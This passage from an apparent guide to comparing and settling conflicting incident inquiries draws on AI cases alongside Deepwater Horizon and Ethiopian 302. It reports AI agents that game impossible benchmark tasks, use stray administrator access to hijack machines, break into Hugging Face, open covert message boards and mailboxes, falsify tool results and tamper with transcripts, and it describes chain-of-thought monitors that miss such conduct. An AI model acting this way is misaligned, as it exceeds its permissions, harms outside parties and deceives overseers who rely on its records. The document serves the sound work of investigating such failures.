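Training also involves chance, so two copies may differ even if removing the data had no effect. Testing each copy 1,000 times would measure those two copies precisely, but it wouldn't show whether a second pair would differ in the same way. The developer should train several pairs, or state that it has only one. If the copy trained without the data still shows the behaviour, other data may have produced the same habit.

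Anthropic also tried adding data instead of removing it. More alignment exercises in reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that the company had kept out of training. This is good evidence that the remedy works, but not of what caused the bias, since a remedy can work without reversing that cause.

### What the model wrote and what happened inside it

A model's chain of thought is often the quickest source of ideas about why it acted. In the dispute over what OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face, for example, their chain of thought is the best evidence so far. But Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

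Chen and colleagues at the company had measured this problem in 2025 by putting hints in test questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of those cases. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a motive is therefore weak evidence that the motive played no part.

Investigators can test the written reasoning by showing the same evidence to fresh copies of the model. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool outputs from the incident, without the history leading up to them. The copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough for the model to interpret, and that something about being in the middle of the task affected its reading.

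Questioning the model afterwards is less reliable. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and it admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply. A model also has no separate memory of the incident, so it has to work out an explanation from the transcript, much as the investigators do.

Researchers use interpretability tools to examine the activity inside a model instead of its words. For example, a probe is a simple detector that researchers train to recognise the activity that accompanies an idea, such as having permission. These tools are not yet reliable enough to establish why a model acted as it did. In 2025, Anthropic researchers who traced the internal steps behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In its recent assessment, Anthropic writes only that interpretability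 evidence "weakly" suggests that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that researchers usually design these tools to explain how a model behaves in general, not to reconstruct a particular past incident. An investigator can use a probe to choose which experiment to run next, but shouldn't base a finding on it alone.

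### How strong is OpenAI's evidence?

OpenAI blames the Hugging Face incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages between agents. It also traces some of the models' habits to training. Most of its published evidence is correlational.

| OpenAI's finding | Kind of evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The 22% of tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board | Correlation | Agents may have worked longer on these tasks and so had more time to find the board |
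| Participation in the board rose with reasoning effort | Correlation, unless OpenAI assigned effort levels at random | Agents with more effort may have had different tasks |
| Related behaviour increased during training | Correlation over time | The model's skill and its tasks may have changed too |
| Compromise of infrastructure fell more than 100-fold under production conditions | Experiment, but preliminary | OpenAI changed the instructions and the surrounding software together |

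The first correlation is very strong. On OpenAI's figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. The chains of thought support a causal link, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Many of them thought of downloading other versions of the target software, which led them to Artifactory. To test the link directly, OpenAI could replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones and give agents the same budget.

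Reasoning effort is hard to separate from task difficulty because an agent that solves its task quickly stops early, while one that can't solve it may use its whole budget. OpenAI could randomly assign reasoning budgets within each task to test whether extra effort raises participation by itself.

The evidence from training covers three behaviours. Cheating rose over the runs behind the incident, and attempts to probe infrastructure rose over part of one run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

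In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a test social media site show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. OpenAI reports that models received a positive reward in cases like this. That is consistent with reward having caused the behaviour, but OpenAI hasn't published an ablation that would show how much difference the reward made.

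OpenAI also believes that agents learned to improvise message boards because it had trained them to work together through an official collaboration tool. If so, a model trained without that tool should use such boards less often. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar suggestion from a researcher, but investigating it was outside their scope.

Only one of the four results, the more than 100-fold fall, clearly comes from an experiment. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the light instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) of a commercial product. With the product's setup, the rate fell to less than 1% of the original. This is good evidence that the conditions OpenAI chose for the evaluation affected how the model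 behaved.

But the result doesn't show whether the instructions or the harness caused the effect, and the answer affects what OpenAI should fix. Testing each change alone would settle this. OpenAI's report also attributes the effect to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to Codex, its coding product, in another. It gives neither the number of runs nor the original rate. If the original rate was 20%, a 100-fold fall would bring it to 0.2%, and OpenAI would need about 1,500 runs without the behaviour to show this with 95% confidence. With 300 such runs, it could claim no more than a 20-fold fall.

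Even if the model clearly went out of bounds less often with the missing instructions restored, that would not show that their absence was the only cause. A model with different training might have stayed within bounds under the light instructions too. OpenAI could test this by running earlier checkpoints and differently trained models under both sets of conditions.

### Did the agents influence each other?

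Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. One wrote that hacking an outside company was beyond its intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But nearly all of these agents were copies of the same model facing similar problems, so they could have reached the same idea separately.

Wijk and colleagues found signs that agents came up with some ideas independently and copied others. Two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing about the first. A third agent later copied the idea after looking at another agent's mailbox. At least three agents also seem to have worked out how to falsify tool results before anyone published an easy method.

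OpenAI accidentally removed one possible influence when it erased the old message board. The founder of the new board didn't know of any earlier board, so agents didn't need the old messages to start another, though OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board existed. To measure the new board's influence, OpenAI would have to run the same tasks with the board blocked.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested peer influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in a shared record of teammates' work, varied one feature of the record, and counted how many agents cheated. Vaid committed to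 the design and predictions of each experiment before starting it.

Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for agents running GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for those running GPT-4.1. Every OpenAI model Vaid tested was susceptible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

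Approval seems to explain part of the effect. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. But even a rejected cheat showed an agent how to pass the faulty test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents considerably reduced cheating if they came early enough. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. When the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

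Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid planted only one cheater in each network, so most agents' exposure depended on what their neighbours happened to do. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second one.

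These experiments make it more plausible that the message board drew agents into the Hugging Face attack, but they can't show how many would have attacked without it. Vaid's agents could make at most 20 tool calls and cheated on a programming test, whereas OpenAI's agents could work for days and broke into another company. Vaid also didn't test the research model that led the attack. The results suggest it would be useful for any rerun to include a version in which an honest agent posts a warning before the attack begins.

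### Using AI systems as analysts

Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents because they had far too much text to read themselves. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators believe that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, but that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

Some of the errors were serious. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The results could depend heavily on how strictly a classifier interpreted its instructions. One classifier found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier versions with looser criteria found around 50%.

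Anthropic's search for incidents had a similar problem. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other case as severe.

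The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attacking models. One analysis agent had played down a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code. When the investigators asked a second to review that case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Two copies of the same model can make the same mistake, so their agreement is not an independent check.

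An analyst can also mistakenly accept the reasoning of the model under investigation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Investigators can reduce these risks in several ways:

- Use a second developer's model as well. The two may share some weaknesses, but a disagreement shows people where to look.
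- Give one analyst only the actions and tool outputs, so that the agent's own explanation can't influence it.
- Have people label a random sample blind, meaning without seeing the AI's labels or knowing which version of the test each transcript came from. The sample should include transcripts that the AI cleared.
- Plant test cases with known answers among the real transcripts, and count how many the AI finds.

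Vaid used a version of the blind check. AI models that didn't know the test conditions read every submission that a program had flagged as cheating, plus a random 10% of the rest. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99% were correct in the next six experiments. The AI readers could have shared mistakes that a person would have caught.

Investigators can estimate how much a search misses by planting cases for it to find. Suppose they insert 50 falsified tool results into copies of real transcripts, and the AI finds 40. If it finds real cases at the same rate, the 96 transcripts in which Wijk and colleagues found falsified results would imply a true total of about 120. Only the 96 is a real figure, but the real search did miss at least one case, falsification by the agent that had founded the message board.

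Planted cases may be easier to detect than real ones, because investigators can plant only the kinds of falsification they have thought of, and an agent may have found a subtler one. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested their estimated times for agents' actions. They checked the estimates against known timestamps, which tend to cluster. Estimating is easy within a cluster, so the test was a poor guide to accuracy over long stretches without timestamps.

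## Comparing the reports and settling what can be settled

When several inquiries have reported on one incident, someone has to put their findings together before a board or a minister can act on them. This is best done by a person who worked on none of the reports, in six steps:

1. Align the chronologies. Convert every time to one clock, and note which times come from a log and which are estimates.
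2. Build a claims table, which sets each inquiry's finding on each question side by side, with the evidence behind it.
3. Mark each conflict by its source, such as scope, standard of proof or a disputed fact.
4. Trace every claim to its underlying evidence. Stop at a log, a transcript or an interview, never at another report.
5. For each conflict that could change a decision, find the one test or record that would decide it.
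6. Before anyone runs the test or opens the record, have the inquiries agree what each possible result would mean.

### Lining up the clocks

The chronologies of the Hugging Face incident agree closely on the break-in itself. OpenAI puts the first leak of internal data at 04:38 on 11 July and the agents' first command on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07. Wijk and colleagues give about 04:40 and about 16:00. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the companies' timelines.

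The two companies' times are further apart for events two days earlier. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives Hugging Face's time for the first recovered root-level command (one with full control of the machine) on the rented sandbox as 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30 and the first confirmed root access to 11:34. Comparing a few later commands that appear in both companies' logs would reveal a time-zone error, because such an error would shift every event by the same amount.

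More likely, OpenAI did not find the earliest commands. Its table shows an agent posting full instructions for exploiting the sandbox at 03:32, half an hour before Hugging Face's entry. Hugging Face's time comes from logs on the sandbox, so it is better evidence of when agents took control. The difference doesn't affect the main findings, but anyone judging how long OpenAI had to notice the attack should start from the earlier time.

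Investigators can also use an aligned chronology to test an explanation. In their summary of the report, Wijk and colleagues write that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours, which means by about 03:00 on 9 July if counted from the first message on the board. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have begun at about 08:00, when agents on the board could already work out the flag for any task. This order fits the view that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked.

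That isn't proof, though. OpenAI reports that agents were already asking on 8 July for public evaluation material hosted on Hugging Face. Some agents also avoided looking at the flag for their own task because they feared disqualification, and may still have wanted a legitimate solution.

### A claims table for the Hugging Face reports

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Likely source of conflict | What would decide it |
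|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents want? | Test solutions (inferred from recovered commands) | Solutions (transcripts, no counts published) | Mainly knowledge of the scorer (labels on 100 agents' reasoning) | Wording and fact | A rerun that offers both, kept apart |
| Did tampering affect the records? | No finding | Not the logs that graders and monitors see | Yes, at least 96 transcripts | Scope or fact | The monitors' logs for those 96 runs |
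| How many tasks were impossible? | No finding | 22% never solved (past results) | 30 to 40% (benchmark authors' estimate) | Definition | How models obtained each accepted answer |
| When did the new board start? | No finding | 16:01 on 8 July | About 23:00 on 8 July | Definition | The founding agent's transcript |
| How many working credentials did one agent find? | No finding | 14 | 2 | Unclear | That agent's transcript |

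"No finding" should stay in the table as it is. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's transcripts, so its silence about tampering supports neither side.

Each entry also needs a date, because inquiries revise their accounts. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* traces how OpenAI's account changed. On 21 July the company said its models were hyper-focused on finding a solution to the benchmark. By late August it had also said that its grader never tested how an agent obtained a flag, and that the agents' efforts had gained them nothing. The later statements bring OpenAI's account closer to those of METR and Redwood, so a table quoting only the July post would exaggerate the conflict.

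Tracing claims to their evidence can change how many independent sources a finding has. The table seems to show two inquiries agreeing on motive and one disagreeing, but the two may not be independent. Hugging Face's timeline, published six days after OpenAI's first post, cites that post for the escape from the sandbox. Hugging Face presents the motive as its own inference and had the agents' commands and submissions to work from, but OpenAI's account may also have influenced it. Notes from before 21 July would show whether its analysts had reached the same conclusion independently.

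Some evidence can be checked without relying on either company. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, says that the benchmark's public code penalises an agent that first sees the flag by a forbidden route. If this is right, the agents' belief in such a check was a reasonable mistake, and it is more plausible that the belief drove their behaviour.

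### Why agreement counts for less when reports share data

Agreement between two reports is weaker evidence when both rely on the same records or analytical tool, or when one borrows from the other.

How independent the Hugging Face reports are of one another depends on the question. To establish what the agents did inside Hugging Face, the company matched commands recovered from the sandbox with its own platform logs. It decoded most of the encrypted material with open-weight models, chiefly GLM-5.2, according to Schneier's reprint of its summary. OpenAI worked from its own records, and METR and Redwood used an OpenAI model to read theirs. Agreement about what the agents did inside Hugging Face is therefore strong evidence, but every account of what happened inside OpenAI ultimately depends on OpenAI's data.

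A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. **The case and all its numbers are invented.** The clinic's email agent has deleted 40 messages, either to hide an earlier mistake or to tidy the inbox. Before reading any report, the clinic's board considers the two motives equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. To update them, it multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is under one motive than under the other:

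new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The first report uses the agent's transcripts. It finds that, before deleting anything, the agent checked whether the server logged deletions. The board judges this four times as likely if the agent was hiding something as if it was not. Starting from even odds, this gives odds of 4 to 1 that the agent was hiding something, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

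Suppose a second team works only from the mail server's log and finds equally strong evidence of hiding. The odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

Suppose instead that the second team reads the same transcripts. It would probably repeat the first team's finding even if that finding were misleading. If it would repeat the finding 95% of the time when the agent was hiding something and 76% of the time when it wasn't, the second report multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.76 = 1.25. The odds become 5 to 1, or 83%, so the board's confidence rises by 3 percentage points instead of 14.

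These numbers can mislead. The factor of four is a judgement, and if reasonable people would put it anywhere from two to eight, the probability of concealment after the first report alone could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The starting odds matter as much. With a factor of four, a board that initially thought concealment only 20% likely would put it at 50% after the first report.

The calculation also assumes that each agent had only one of two possible motives, but many of the real agents did not fit that assumption. Of the 100 whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues had labelled, 66 also showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 25 hoped to reset the program they were supposed to attack.

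Shared records also limit how confident a board can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the transcripts would point to concealment whether or not there was any, perhaps because the agent had altered them. Starting from even odds, no number of reports based on those transcripts could justify odds above 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. A board should use this arithmetic to decide whether a second report is worth commissioning and which records that report should use, but it shouldn't publish the resulting percentage as a finding.

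### Agreeing in advance what a test would mean

The agreement should cover every possible result, including an inconclusive one. For the dispute about OpenAI's records, it could be very short. A neutral person would retrieve whatever OpenAI's graders and monitors recorded for the 96 transcripts with falsified entries.

| Result | Meaning agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| The monitors' logs show what really ran | OpenAI's statement stands for these cases, and both reports explain that the transcripts are a separate record |
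| The monitors' logs contain the false entries | OpenAI corrects its statement |
| The logs no longer exist, or no monitor was running | The question stays open, and OpenAI stops citing the logs as intact |

The motive is harder to test. Investigators would learn very little about it by telling agents that nobody will check how they got the flag and seeing whether they still attack Hugging Face. Under both accounts, the agents would submit the flag they can already work out, and stop.

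A better test would use a mock copy of Hugging Face with no connection to the internet. It would keep the solutions and the scorer's code in separate places and log what each agent looked for first. It would leave out recordings of earlier attempts, because those could serve either purpose. The inquiries might agree that OpenAI would revise its account if at least 70% of the agents looked for the scorer's code first, and that METR and Redwood would revise theirs if at least 70% looked for the solutions first. Any result in between would count as mixed motives.

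OpenAI would have to unlock its research model for this. The inquiries could use GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but it played only a small part in the attack, so they should also agree beforehand how much weight to give a result from Sol alone.

### Deepwater Horizon: one device, two explanations

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and clamps for closing the well, stood on the sea floor about 1,500 metres below. It included a pair of blades called the blind shear ram. As the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains, the ram was meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well when all else had failed. It did not seal the well, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

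Crews raised the device that September and took it to a NASA site near New Orleans. The federal joint investigation hired Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian engineering firm, to examine it. DNV's main finding was that the drill pipe had been off-centre, so the blades could not close fully (*Government releases DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP*, Oil & Gas Journal, March 2011). DNV thought that flow from the well had pushed the pipe upwards until it jammed higher in the stack and bowed sideways. It judged that the blades had most likely closed on 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered them, but could not rule out that they had closed on the night of the explosion.

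The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, published a different explanation in June 2014. It accepted that the pipe was off-centre but disagreed about what had bent it and when the blades had closed.

CSB attributes the bending to "effective compression", which can occur when the pressure inside a pipe is much higher than the pressure outside. In trying to stop the blowout, the crew closed other parts of the preventer around the pipe and briefly sealed the well. The resulting pressure difference buckled the pipe out of the blades' reach. According to Drilling Contractor's *CSB report*, this probably happened in the first minutes of the blowout. Mufson (2014), in *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer*, adds that, according to the CSB, the blades probably did close that night but punctured the pipe instead of cutting it.

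After the explosion cut the preventer off from the rig that night, the blades could close only if one of two control pods, called blue and yellow, triggered them automatically. CSB's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) found faults in both pods. Bad wiring had drained a battery in the blue pod, which disabled it. In the yellow pod, someone had miswired a valve so that its two coils worked against each other. The CSB concluded that the yellow pod probably still worked because a flat battery had disabled one of the coils, which let the other open the valve.

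### Why the same hardware gave two answers

The two inquiries had slightly different evidence. CSB's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014) explains that DNV examined the blowout preventer in two phases, the first for the joint investigation and the second with funding from BP, which had operated the well. The CSB and its consultants were excluded from the second phase and obtained the information only later. The CSB could therefore use results that DNV did not have when it reported in March 2011.

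The conflict is also partly about confidence. DNV considered 22 April most likely and the CSB 20 April, but DNV had explicitly left the earlier date open.

The remaining disagreement depends largely on how much charge the yellow pod's batteries held on the night of 20 April, which nobody measured at the time. Crews also raised that pod and replaced the valve during the emergency. Later tests could therefore show that the CSB's sequence was possible, but not that it happened. The CSB's account deserves considerable weight because it draws on more data and explains both the buckling and the trigger. But it requires two faults to have cancelled each other out at the right moment, so the date is still an inference.

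If the CSB is right, a crew can bend the pipe out of the blades' reach by following its training, and testing the two pods together can hide a fault in either. An operator who had read only DNV's report would have had less reason to check the wiring. Transocean, which owned the rig, welcomed that report as confirmation that the preventer was in proper working order. But both accounts support using blades that can cut a pipe wherever it lies, so the industry could adopt them without settling the date. Federal rules issued in 2016 required equipment that moves the pipe into position for cutting.

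### Rules for a later re-examination

The CSB could offer a new explanation four years after the disaster because the device and the test results still existed. An AI incident may need a second look for the same reason, especially if researchers develop better tools for examining a model's internal activity. Four rules would make that easier:

- Nobody destroys the evidence when the first inquiry closes, including the raw results of failed tests.
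- Every inquiry may watch the tests and gets all the results, whoever pays for them. A company that funds a test should not decide who sees it.
- People with a stake may advise on a test but should not carry it out alone. In December 2010 the CSB asked for work on the preventer to stop because staff of Transocean and Cameron, the manufacturer, were taking a hands-on part in it.
- The later report separates what comes from new data, what comes from a new analysis of old data, and what is a different judgement about the same analysis.

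The last rule is meant to keep readers from assuming that the newest report is the best. A later team has more time and can learn from earlier mistakes, but memories have faded. The object under investigation may also have changed, though a stored checkpoint does not deteriorate.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302: a dispute left out of the report

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, a sensor on the left of the nose began giving a reading of almost 75 degrees for the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, which was far too high. Flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The same software had contributed to the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX less than five months earlier.

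Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau led the inquiry. The NTSB took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States. France's equivalent, the BEA, had extracted the data from the flight recorders. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022 and named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. The other two agencies accepted that MCAS was central but disputed two other parts of the report.

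| Question | Ethiopia's report | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the sensor fail? | Electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's manufacture | NTSB: an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane |
| Did the crew's actions contribute? | It emphasised MCAS and Boeing's failure to give pilots adequate information | NTSB and BEA: the crew used the electric trim too little and left the thrust too high |

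Both sides agreed on the recorder data, which showed that the sensor's heater failed at almost the same moment as its reading jumped. Ethiopia's investigators took this as a sign of an electrical fault, citing earlier electrical problems on the aircraft and the lack of any trace of a bird. The NTSB replied that the heater is part of the vane, so losing the vane would cause both failures at once. That is the simpler explanation, and it matches recordings from earlier bird strikes. But the NTSB drew on work by the sensor's manufacturer, which had an interest in the answer. Finding the vane or bird remains near the runway would have done much more to resolve the disagreement than further argument about the recording.

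The answer affects who has to do what. A bird strike is a known hazard, and Boeing had already introduced the main remedy, software that no longer relies on a single sensor. An electrical fault from the factory could exist in other aircraft, so airlines would have to check for it.

The dispute about the crew resembles the one over Erebus. The BEA wrote that the pilots had not followed the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed before MCAS first acted, and that the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot. Ethiopia's investigators had studied the same flight but gave these observations much less weight. The NTSB did not use the crew's errors to excuse the design, but complained that Ethiopia's investigators had missed a chance to examine how pilots respond to several alarms at once, which Boeing's designers had misjudged.

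Each side could be suspected of bias, since the Ethiopian state owns the airline and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. The BEA had less at stake, though a French company makes the engines jointly with an American one. The BEA's agreement with the NTSB about the crew is useful, but it doesn't count as two independent observations because both agencies were interpreting the same recordings.

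ICAO's Annex 13 has a rule for such disputes. The state leading an investigation sends its draft report to the other states involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. The lead state must then either amend the draft or, if the commenting state wishes, append the comments to the report. Only comments on technical points that the states could not agree on can be appended.

Ethiopia did not append the comments. According to the NTSB, the report instead linked to an outdated version of them, and the finding about electrical faults included material the NTSB had not been able to review before publication. The NTSB and the BEA therefore published their objections on their own websites over the following weeks. Anyone who reads only the Ethiopian report can easily miss that two highly experienced agencies dispute part of it.

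### A right to attach dissent

The split Canadian board at Gander at least published its dissent. Ethiopian 302 shows that a right to dissent is weak if the lead investigator can decide whether to honour it. For AI incidents, the inquiries should put the right into their agreement at the start, with terms like these:

- Any inquiry that took part may attach a statement to the report itself, and the lead may not edit it. The same applies to individual members of a team.
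- If the lead adds or changes an important finding after the comments come in, it circulates the new text again, with a short deadline.
- A dissent addresses specific findings, cites its evidence and names the result that would change the dissenter's mind. The lead answers each point in the same document.
- A missed deadline does not delay publication. The dissenter can add the statement to the online version later.

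The company under investigation should also be able to attach a statement, labelled as coming from an interested party. This would be more open than the usual practice of negotiating over the draft. If OpenAI had attached a signed page of objections to the METR and Redwood report, readers could have judged the objections themselves. The company would still need a way to remove real secrets before publication.

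A company's lawyers or a member with a grievance could use a right to dissent to create doubt about a sound finding. Requiring evidence for each point and printing the reply beside the dissent both limit this. Readers may still give both sides equal credit, so the lead should state plainly how strong it considers the objection.

### One merged account or separate reports?

After the comparison, the teams could write a single final account together. A board would then have one document to act on, and the company couldn't pick the report it liked best. Writing together also forces teams to notice when they are using the same term to mean different things. OpenAI and the outside investigators would probably have quickly discovered that they meant different things by "a task no model could solve".

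But every team has to agree to the wording of a merged account, and the easiest way to get agreement is to make the disputed sentences vaguer. Everyone who reported on the Hugging Face attack could accept "Agents sought information relevant to the evaluation", but an engineer couldn't use it to decide whether to hide the solutions or remove the impossible tasks. A merged account also gives the most reluctant participant something close to a veto, and readers can no longer tell which findings two teams reached separately.

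In English civil courts, a judge can order the experts for opposing sides to meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement listing where they agree, where they disagree, and why. The experts in the Post Office case did this, and their agreement about Horizon's bugs carried weight because one of them was the Post Office's own expert.

For most serious AI incidents, the best arrangement is a shared chronology, separate reports on the causes, and a two- or three-page joint statement of differences. The statement should come out on the same day as the reports and contain the claims table, the tests that would settle each conflict, and any action that all the teams support regardless of which team is right. A merged report makes more sense when the teams already agree on the causes, or when users need an urgent warning and the remaining disputes would not change it.

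OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood could still write such a statement. Three of the five conflicts in the claims table could be settled just by checking records that OpenAI should already hold, and a fourth by checking how its models obtained the answers it accepted. The fifth, over the motive, would require a new experiment.

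## Reporting a cause that remains unresolved

Some questions remain open even after investigators have run every available test. Nobody measured the charge in the Deepwater Horizon's batteries on the night of the blowout, and no later test can determine it. When an inquiry cannot establish a cause, it should publish an open finding, which says so and sets out what the inquiry knows about the possible causes. Reporting only "undetermined" may be honest, but it does little to help a board decide whether to switch a model back on.

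### What an open finding contains

None of the reports on the Hugging Face incident explains why so many of OpenAI's agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The table shows how an open finding on that question might read. **The list of causes and the percentages are invented.**

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Causes still possible | A time or budget limit ended the runs (50%); a server fault killed them (25%); staff stopped them (15%); something else (10%) |
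| Evidence for and against | The agents stopped at the same moment, which suggests a cause outside them. OpenAI dates its discovery of the problem to 19 July, which counts against a deliberate stop by staff |
| Confidence | Low, because the evidence comes almost entirely from the agents' own transcripts |
| Missing evidence, and why | The records of the software that scheduled the runs, which OpenAI has not published |
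| Reopening conditions | OpenAI releases those records, or many agents stop together in another evaluation |

Investigators should reserve some probability for causes they have not identified. If they divide all of it among the causes they have named, they are claiming to have considered every possible cause.

If a report explains why evidence is missing, readers can judge whether it might become available. A record that was never made can't be recovered, but someone may later release records that a company or an archive is withholding, such as the interviews that Fukushima's new regulator could not obtain.

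Reopening conditions are evidence, specified in advance, that would require an inquiry to reopen. ICAO's Annex 13 requires a state to reopen an air accident investigation if "new and significant evidence" appears, but the state decides what is significant. Naming a specific record or event makes it harder to dispute whether the condition has been met. Someone also needs to be responsible for watching for it, especially if the inquiry is a commission that will dissolve.

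### "No evidence found" and "looked and could have found it"

Suppose the clinic's vendor reports no evidence that anyone opened the leaked patient files. This is good news if the recipient's mail service logs every opening and the vendor has read the complete log. Without such a log, the vendor still doesn't know whether anyone opened the files.

How much an empty search lowers the probability of a cause depends on how likely the search was to detect it. Suppose investigators think it 50% likely that an agent tampered with a log. If their search would catch tampering nine times in ten and finds none, the probability falls to about 9%. If it would catch tampering only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47%. In either case, the investigators could truthfully write "we found no evidence of tampering".

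Investigators should state what they searched, how they searched it, and how often the method finds planted cases. They should also name the periods and records they could not search. For example, Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents had deleted evidence, but their finding covers only the period up to 13 July.

### Stating likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies often have to report on questions they can't settle. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, assigns a range of probabilities to each standard phrase for expressing likelihood.

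| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state their confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the evidence. An analyst can think something very likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one doubtful source. The directive tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

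The US intelligence agencies' assessment of the origin of COVID-19 is an example of this form of reporting. In August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural infection from an animal, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and three did not choose. The published summary listed evidence the agencies lacked, including clinical samples from the earliest cases. The Department of Energy moved to the laboratory explanation in 2023 and the CIA did so in January 2025, both with low confidence. Without the confidence labels, a reader could mistake these two small changes of view for a breakthrough.

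AI inquiries could adopt this scale, but each report should print it, because the ATSB's "probable" starts at 66%, while an American analyst may use "likely" for a 55% chance.

### The Boeing 737 rudder: an open finding that investigators later closed

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, was approaching Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. After 21 months, the NTSB reported that it "could not identify conclusive evidence" to explain the crash.

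NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001) names the two explanations the board considered most likely and explains why it could not confirm either. One was a fault in the controls that turn the aircraft's nose left or right. Investigators had found anomalies in the rudder system, but the pilots could have easily countered any rudder movement these would have caused. The other was a rotor, a violent horizontal whirl of air that can form near mountains. The weather was right for one, but too little was known about rotors to say whether one could have caused the crash.

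On 8 September 1994 another 737, USAir flight 427, crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. On 9 June 1996 the pilots of Eastwind Airlines flight 517 briefly lost control of a 737 near Richmond, Virginia, but recovered and landed. Unlike the crashes, this near miss left investigators with an undamaged rudder system and a crew who could describe what the aircraft did.

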